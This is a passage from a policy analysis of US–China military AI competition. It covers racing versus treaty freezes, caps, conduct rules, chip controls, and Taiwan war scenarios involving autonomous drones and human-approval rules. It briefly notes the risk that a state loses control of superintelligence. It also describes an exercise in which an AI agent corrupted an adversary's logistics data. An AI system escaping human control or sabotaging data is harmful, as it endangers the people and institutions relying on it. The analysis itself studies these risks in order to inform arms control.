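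But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the state would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So the conclusion depends on racing alone being a bad outcome even for the state that wins.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is more dangerous if, as its supporters assume, superintelligence would overpower any army. A nuclear-armed rival might then attack before the project was finished. The winner might also lose control of a technology stronger than its own forces, or the few people controlling it might seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely a loss of control is.

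Most military AI raises these dangers far less. If only one country builds better drone software, it gets better drones, so a prisoner's dilemma usually describes the situation more accurately. Katzke and Futerman are themselves pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and they would leave drones and cyberwarfare to separate agreements.

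Even with superintelligence, fear of the other side can lead a country to abandon restraint. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the technology, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

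### The leader's options in the example

Suppose again that the lead is growing 30% a year. The table scores the United States' options. It assumes that acting carefully alone reduces the lead by 5 points and each side's accident risk by 6 points, that selling chips reduces the lead by another 5 points, and that withholding more chips increases it by 5 points.

| Option | Lead in year five | Accident risk avoided by each side | Score for the United States | Score for China |
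|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race on | 37 | 0 | 37 | −37 |
| Freeze the lead by treaty | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Agree a cap that lets the lead reach 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 | −20 |
| Agree a conduct rule that leaves the lead alone | 37 | 10 | 47 | −27 |
| Spend some of the lead on safety, without a deal | 32 | 6 | 38 | −26 |
| Sell chips in return for the conduct rule | 32 | 10 | 42 | −22 |
| Deny China more chips | 42 | 0 | 42 | −42 |

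The freeze is the worst of these options for the United States and the best for China. Selling chips in exchange for a rule and denying them are equally good for the United States, but China is 20 points better off with the sale. That difference matters even to an American official if China can act before it falls too far behind.

The United States can keep racing without anyone's consent and without worrying that China will cheat on an agreement. Sarah Kreps offers an unusual defense of racing in the RAND collection. She argues that the most dangerous period may be the one in which governments do not know what their rivals' AI can do, so getting through it quickly could reduce miscalculation. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners. The false report about the Chinese ship this spring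 fits Brundage's view better, because the danger came from America's own AI rather than from uncertainty about China's.

### A freeze gets harder to keep

Even if the lead is growing slowly enough for Washington to accept a freeze, the freeze has to last. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

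If the follower cheated on the first day of a pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it started cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, so both sides must pay for closer monitoring. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would mean the two sides never entered the agreement.

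At the start, monitoring with a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, because a country that is caught goes back to an expensive and dangerous race. But a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success, and a defence minister might not accept that risk.

Gan's results suggest that a stronger China would make a freeze harder to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal computing power might make both governments more willing to talk, but it would leave each with less time to react if the other cheated.

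A time limit would help with some of this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A shorter freeze is also slightly easier for a leader to accept. In the ten-point example, if the accident savings build up evenly, the United States would accept a one-year freeze with its lead growing by up to 20% a year, while the limit for a five-year freeze is 15%.

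Aarne and Petrie expect the follower to press for a freeze early, while it still has military and economic leverage. China has not asked for a freeze on military AI, perhaps because it expects to catch up or doubts that a freeze would hold.

### Limits that let the lead grow

Aarne and Petrie think a leader would much prefer what they call a sovereignty guarantee. Under this guarantee, the leader keeps developing AI but makes a verifiable promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. In the example, this would reduce how much each point of lead harms China without reducing the lead.

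Aarne and Petrie concede that checking such a promise would be extremely hard in the long run. A treaty could ban known threats such as advanced missile defences, but AI might produce others that nobody foresaw. By then, the follower might be too weak to demand better terms.

A ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model would also let the lead grow. Finke points out that better methods and data would keep improving models under the ceiling, and that governments could raise it in steps. Aarne and Petrie add that a country with more computing power overall could use what it doesn't need for training to run AI systems as researchers. That currently favours the United States, so Washington has more reason to accept this ceiling than a true freeze, and Beijing has less.

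For military AI, narrow conduct rules still look like the easiest limits that allow growth. They need less verification than a sovereignty guarantee, although some, such as requiring human approval for every shot, would be hard to check.

### Spending part of the lead

A leader can also slow down without an agreement, and it may have more time than its lead in months suggests. A follower that learns by copying has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan gives a formula for how long it takes to catch a leader that stops completely:

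T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower copies each month, and u is the ratio of its gains from copying to its gains from its own research when the leader stops. In the earlier example, where the lead settles at 8 points because the follower copies a quarter of the gap each month, u is 2 and T is about 4.4 months, although the follower was only 2.7 months behind before the leader stopped.

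In Gan's main scenario, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for 12 months. If it uses the year for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length would lower it to 27%. The scenario assumes a very high risk to begin with, so these percentages are not good estimates of the real danger. But they suggest that a leader can get much of the benefit of a short mutual pause by pausing alone.

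Slowing down in the wrong way can increase the risk of catastrophe. In the same scenario, a monthly cap on the leader's risk raises the global chance of catastrophe to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process, when AI is most capable, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

The military version could be as ordinary as a few more weeks of testing before a new model helps choose targets. With a lead of three months or more, the United States could probably do this and stay ahead, although it would go against the direction of Hegseth's memorandum.

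### Selling chips or withholding them

American chips are probably what China most wants from any deal on AI. Brundage suggests making access to new chips, design tools and cloud computing depend on whether a country complies with agreed safety standards. If inspectors confirmed a violation, the supplier could stop exports or even switch off chips remotely.

In the example, the United States could give up nearly 10 points of lead in chips for the conduct rule and still come out ahead. In practice, it would be trading chips it could not easily take back for behaviour that China could change at any time. A remote off-switch would solve this for Washington but create a problem for Beijing, since the United States could use the switch in a crisis unrelated to AI safety. Brundage acknowledges that the mechanism would need careful design to avoid unacceptable security risks. Delivering the chips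 in small batches, as each side keeps its part of the bargain, might be easier to accept.

American policy is going the other way. The November 2026 chip rule came in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent kept the two subjects apart. This suggests Washington was not offering to relax chip controls in return for an understanding on military AI.

Denial does not require China's agreement, which is a great practical advantage, but it is less clear how much it would extend the lead. In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months. If these estimates are even roughly right, protecting models from theft and distillation could matter more than another round of chip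 rules.

Successful denial also changes which agreements are possible. If denial raises the lead's growth from 10% to 30% a year, L rises from 16 to 37, and Washington refuses a freeze it would otherwise have accepted. The controls may give the United States something to trade, but it has less reason to trade them for a cap the better they work.

### If the follower acts first

The scores for racing on and for denial hold only if China accepts falling further behind. Suppose, as before, that China can start a conflict worth −30 to each side. If the chance that it does so is above about 25%, racing on is worth less to the United States than even the freeze.

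Nobody knows the real chance of a Chinese attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players do not bear the consequences, however, and a real Chinese attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war. If Fearon is right, such an attack is also less likely because a China that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from an American lead. But Chinese leaders would act on their beliefs about American AI, which might be wrong.

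Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then copy it and try to put it to better use. This possibility is more reassuring because China would have little incentive to attack laboratories whose work it hoped to acquire, though it would have strong reason to spy on them.

Without effective chip controls and tighter security, the US lead over China may not grow much. But if these measures stop China from following closely behind, they also remove its most peaceful way of catching up. A US government that relies on them therefore has a greater need for a believable promise about what it will do with its lead, and for working channels to Beijing, than one that expects China to keep pace.

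## How Taiwan raises the price of restraint

The value of a lead in military AI depends on what the United States and China might fight over, and Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between them. The Chinese Communist Party has regarded the island as part of China since 1949 and reserves the right to take it by "non-peaceful means". Taiwan governs itself and buys many of its weapons from the United States.

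In the ten-point example, the United States would accept a five-year freeze if it expected its lead to stay below 20 points without one. If the prospect of a war over Taiwan made each point worth twice as much, that limit would fall to 15 (10 + 10/2). It would then refuse a freeze if it expected its lead to grow by more than about 8% a year, instead of 15%.

A specific war also makes the disadvantages of a limit easier to see. Officials planning for Taiwan know the distances and the likely targets, so they can work out which attacks a rule would prevent, while officials who worry about rivalry in general can only guess which capability will matter.

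The United States has long avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) recount in *Hellscape for Taiwan* that President Biden repeatedly said it would, while President Trump has been more equivocal and wants Taiwan to spend 10% of its GDP on defence. Because neither side can be sure what the United States would do, China's military has to plan for American intervention and Taiwan's has to plan for fighting alone.

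### What the 2027 date means

Many American discussions of Taiwan treat 2027 as a deadline. The date became prominent in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Pacific, testified to the Senate about when China might be ready to seize the island. According to Takshashila Institution's *China’s Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026), his assessment apparently rested on a speech in which Xi told the military to bring a target forward from 2035 to 2027. Nobody has released the text of the speech. William Burns, then CIA director, said in February 2023 that Xi wanted the military ready by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade in that year or any other.

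US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that China does not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification. According to the Arms Control Association, they added that Chinese officials think an amphibious invasion would carry "a high risk of failure". Reuters noted that the Pentagon had said a few months earlier that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. These judgements are compatible because the Pentagon was describing China's capability, while the intelligence agencies were describing its intentions.

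The latest official view is from Admiral Samuel Paparo, the current Pacific commander, who spoke on 5 December 2026. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) quotes him as refusing to treat 2027 as a "go by date" but warning that Chinese confidence is increasing. He said China had added more than 30 warships, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months, and now has more than 1,200 satellites, up from 274 in 2021. Both admirals also wanted more money or weapons for their command, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

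The belief that a war could come soon matters more for arms control than the exact year. A five-year freeze signed now would last until the end of 2031, and military planners in both countries think they might need their weapons before then.

### What China would have to do

To take Taiwan by force, China would have to find and strike ships and bases, carry an army across a 170-kilometre-wide strait, and win before American forces could gather. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy could land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the roughly 156,000 the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. China would need many crossings, so it plans to requisition civilian ships to help.

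For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They conclude that those forces could struggle to coordinate their different services, hunt submarines and hit targets they had not planned for. An aircraft carrier, unlike an air base, could be hundreds of kilometres away a day after a satellite photographs it.

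The Chinese military is trying to buy AI that would help with these problems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 of its purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. The military repeatedly sought software that combines data from several sensors to track ships, or that recognises submarines from sonar. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and schedules of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments rather than finished weapons.

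Chinese officers have also written about speeding up the attack itself. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals linked to the military. In one, two writers from the Eastern Theater Command, which would lead a war over Taiwan, describe software that publishes a live list of targets, compares the available weapons and automatically assigns the strikes, much as a ride-hailing app assigns cars. Wang and colleagues doubt that current AI could make such decisions reliably in a confused battle. They also caution that the articles may not match what units do.

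For the landing or a blockade, China is developing autonomous drone swarms, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025).

Probasco and colleagues report that China's military wants AI partly to make up for officers it sees as weak. Requiring human approval for every strike would make it depend on those officers again, so the Party may resist such a rule even though it values control. Chinese units also have both a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree under pressure even if the software presents them with a target quickly.

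### What the defenders would have to do

The United States and Taiwan would have to find an invasion fleet and hit it from a distance while China jammed their communications. In 2024 Paparo said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay China for a month while other forces arrived. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because Taiwan could use cheap short-range drones and would not have to wait for American help.

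In Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan, Taiwan would use tens of thousands of drones, starting about 80 kilometres from its coast, with denser attacks as the fleet approached. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs about 27 minutes to cover that distance, and in that time a ship travelling at 15 knots moves about 12 kilometres. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can tell the drone where the ship has gone, so it has to find a target itself. They would let these drones attack any ship they encounter. Some underwater drones would wait and count passing ships before exploding, to improve the chance of hitting something valuable.

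Researchers estimate that 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles, fired together, would damage about ten ships, with the drones accounting for only two or three. China has more than 140 large surface warships, so Taiwan would have to repeat such raids many times. The estimate is the researchers' own calculation and has not been tested against a real Chinese fleet.

If a rule required a person to approve each target, and jamming left only one drone in five with a working link, Taiwan would need 500 drones to do the work of 100. The rule would also apply to some old weapons. A sea mine explodes without anyone's approval, and a Harpoon missile can pick out a ship with its own radar.

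The drone plan would comply with Bessent's narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding, because a general would order the attack, but it would probably violate the broadest version every time a drone selected a ship to attack.

The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend the island because communications may be impossible. It estimated that such weapons were at least five years away, but its timeline of the Pentagon's programme stops in December 2024, and AI has improved quickly since then. Pettyjohn and Campbell's simpler drones also need much less AI. The Belfer study predicts that, because of the risk of escalation, American leaders would mostly not let autonomous weapons attack during a blockade, which it considers China's most likely strategy. Washington would therefore give up little by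 accepting a strict approval rule that applied only short of open war.

China's response could make the rule a greater handicap in wartime. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said supporters of the American plan should prepare to "burn in hell", and that Chinese experts took the plan seriously and discussed countering it with lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. If China gets better at jamming, the defenders will have more reason to build drones that need no link to an operator.

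The table gives a rough judgement of what limits would cost each side in a war.

| Task | What AI could add | Cost of a capability cap | Cost of human approval for every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: find ships and submarines | Combines satellite, radar and sonar data | High, since it would protect the American lead under the sea | Almost none, because finding a ship is not firing at it |
| China: strike before they move | Matches weapons to targets in seconds | High | Fairly high, especially if officers are slow |
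| China: cross and land | Coordinates drone swarms and supplies | High for swarms | High where the defenders jam its links |
| United States and Taiwan: spot preparations | Watches ports and sea lanes with drones | Moderate | Almost none |
| United States and Taiwan: hit the fleet | Lets drones find ships without a link | Very high, because the plan depends on numbers | Very high |

### What war games can show

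*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the best-known public war game on Taiwan, which simulated a Chinese amphibious invasion 24 times. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but suffered heavy losses. AI was not the deciding factor. The result is almost four years old, so it leaves out the ships and missiles that Paparo described.

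A war game built around AI-controlled weapons gives a more modest picture of what they can do. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day exercise in November 2025 with an American team, a Chinese team and a control team that decided the results. The American team had long-range underwater drones that would mostly operate without communications. Swarms of these drones sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, but in the shallow Taiwan Strait the Chinese team destroyed them faster than replacements could arrive. Garlauskas concludes that the drones would be useful only in large numbers, and even then would not be decisive.

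How the fighting started is more relevant to arms control. The organisers opened with a Taiwanese drone colliding with a Chinese military aircraft. The aircraft crashed, and Chinese media reported deaths. China then imposed a quarantine, forcing cargo bound for Taiwan through mainland ports for inspection. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and soon afterwards exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and fired on bases in Taiwan.

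Experienced people playing China found it reasonable to escalate without knowing who had sunk their ship. But this was a single game, with drones still in development and an opening crisis the organisers invented, so it can't show how likely such a chain of events is.

Invasion may also be the wrong war to study. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) reports that 25 experts who spent two days planning China's side at Syracuse University in August 2025 came to question the invasion scenarios that dominate American planning. If a blockade is more likely, Washington and Beijing could keep stricter rules on autonomous weapons than planning for an invasion would suggest. The most useful experiment for this question would compare a force that needs human approval for each target with one that doesn't, but none of these games did so.

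### Arms sales and arms talks

Disputes over Taiwan also interrupt negotiations. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, eight months after they began, saying they could not continue while Washington sold weapons to Taiwan. In *The nuclear arms race never ended*, published in The Hill, Michael Mazza called the suspension unsurprising, arguing that Beijing had never wanted limits on its arsenal and often cancels security talks to punish the United States.

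Mazza may be right that the arms sales were partly an excuse. But Xi still agreed to the Lima statement four months after the suspension, although American arms sales had not ended. China seems to have been willing to cut off a long process between officials while staying open to a short statement between presidents. A hotline or a one-sentence rule can survive such interruptions much better than a cap, which would need years of talks and then years of inspections.

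Arms sales provide frequent occasions for a break, and a single sale can give Beijing grounds to complain again years later. Taiwan moved to buy 66 F-16V fighters in 2019, but the first two arrived only recently. On 6 October 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry responded to reports of the delivery by repeating that it firmly opposed such sales (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026)). Taiwan expected the other 64 by the end of the year.

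Nine days later, China's embassy in Washington said at a briefing that arms control consultations were possible, but that the United States had to create the conditions, in particular by respecting Beijing's key interests, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Xi then met Trump in November and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks while Taiwan was still waiting for most of the jets. China's position looks softer than it did in July 2024, but Beijing can still cite Taiwan as a reason to stop talking.

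Another problem with a cap is that Taiwan would not be a party to it. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to field no more than 50,000 armed drones. Taiwan could still build its own, and its legislature has approved a six-year budget of about $7.3 billion for uncrewed systems (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*). China would want the cap to count those drones, or at least to stop Washington from supplying more. But the Reagan administration assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island. Negotiating with Beijing over Taiwan's drones would put that assurance in doubt.

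The dispute over Taiwan also makes nuclear limits harder to agree on. Goldstein argues that China is building more warheads largely so that the United States cannot use nuclear threats to keep it from taking Taiwan. If so, Beijing would see a cap on warheads as also limiting its options on Taiwan.

### The chip factories

Taiwan also makes the chips behind the American lead in AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces Nvidia's best chips, and although it now has a factory in Arizona, most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan. US intelligence agencies warned in their March 2026 assessment that a war would disrupt critical technology supply chains, according to Particle's *U.S. Intelligence*.

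According to a popular argument, this "silicon shield" protects Taiwan. China needs Taiwan's chips too, so it would hurt itself by attacking, and the United States would have a strong reason to step in. The opposite argument is that the factories make an attack more likely, either because China could capture them or because destroying them would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China.

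Capturing the factories is the weaker of these motives, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and materials, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Someone could also disable the equipment before Chinese troops arrived.

The idea that China could gain from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories is harder to dismiss. Suppose the United States has 200 units of AI computing power and adds 100 a year, while China has 20 and adds 10 a year, 5 of them from chips made in Taiwan. After three years they would have 500 and 50. If a war stopped Taiwan's production, and the United States could then add only 10 a year and China only 5, they would have 230 and 35. China would have less computing power than without the war, but it would trail the United States by 195 units instead of 450. A government that cared only about relative gains might see that as an improvement.

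American chip controls weaken the deterrent that Taiwan's chip factories provide, because China loses less if a war destroys factories whose best products it cannot buy. This adds to China's motive, as the follower in AI, to act before it falls too far behind. But even with the factories destroyed, China would still have far less computing power than the United States. It would also have to pay for the war, and the war would probably disrupt its trade with much of the world. The Communist Party also claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed.

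Little public evidence shows how Chinese leaders weigh Taiwan's chip factories, which are probably a secondary consideration in any decision to attack. The factories may matter more to the American decision to intervene, although that effect should weaken as production moves to Arizona. They certainly make a limit on computing power less attractive to the United States, which has good reason to fill its data centres now because it could lose its main chip supplier.

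### Why a crisis there is also the best argument for rules

The prospect of a war over Taiwan makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes an accident more dangerous. If avoiding accidents were worth 20 points to each country instead of 10, the American limit in the ten-point example would go back up from 15 to 20 (10 + 20/2). Whether Taiwan makes an agreement harder overall therefore depends on whether officials worry more about losing a war there or about starting one by mistake.

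*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) gives several reasons to fear a mistake. In naval missile warfare, the side that makes the first effective attack usually wins, so a commander who thinks an attack has begun has good reason not to wait. China regards the Taiwan Strait as its own, while the United States regards it as international waters, so the two would probably disagree about who caused a collision there. Software that speeds up decisions would leave less time to find out what had happened.

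AI could also cause the false alarm. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests for systems that predict political and military events from news reports and social media. Such a system might detect American warships leaving Japan at short notice and report that an attack is likely, when the ships are only avoiding a typhoon. An experienced officer might catch the error, but the Chinese military wants these systems partly because it doubts its officers. Wang and colleagues found very little discussion of escalation risks in the Chinese military journals they read, though secret studies may cover the subject.

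An enemy could cause the errors deliberately. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent playing the adversary targeted the data that American forces used to schedule cargo and forecast demand. A commander with corrupted data might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software failure or the start of a war.

However, drones could make some incidents safer. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Predator drone over the Black Sea, and the drone was lost. Nobody died, and the two countries did not go to war. Shugart thinks that in a full crisis, both sides might use drones to show resolve without killing anyone, and that agreed rules might not help much by then. Using drones this way works best when nobody is aboard anything that sinks or crashes, but in *Aquatic Tiger* both the aircraft and the frigate had crews.

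### Rules that fit both war plans

A rule has the best chance if both armed forces could keep it in peacetime without preparing differently for war. Several might qualify:

- **Safe encounters.** The United States and China have agreements from 2014 and 2015 on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Shugart points out that the first seems to exclude uncrewed warships and that the second is ambiguous about drones. Extending both would take no weapon away from either side.
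- **A signal for lost control.** A drone that stopped obeying its operators would broadcast a warning. Both navies would switch this off in a war, because it would reveal the drone's position, but a peacetime collision is where it would be most useful.
- **No nuclear weapons on drones.** Washington could probably accept this easily. China is a harder case, given its reported interest in autonomous nuclear weapons.
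- **A human order for every attack.** A person would decide to attack and set the area and the time limit, and the weapons could then choose ships inside it. Taiwan's drone plan could comply. China's could too, unless it really intends to let software assign strikes without an officer's order.
- **Human approval of each target short of open war.** This would cover a quarantine or a blockade. The difficulty is agreeing on when open war has begun, particularly if each side thinks the other fired first.

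A cap on drone numbers would fail this test, and so would a requirement for human approval of each target during an invasion. A limit on AI that finds submarines would also fail. The United States might like that limit, but China would almost certainly refuse it.

China may object even to the easy rules, on the grounds that safer encounters help American forces stay near its coast. Shugart suggests that the United States could start alone by declaring that it will apply the existing agreements to its own drones. That would not depend on Beijing's consent or the next arms sale, although Shugart warns that China might become more suspicious of a rule because Washington adopted it first.
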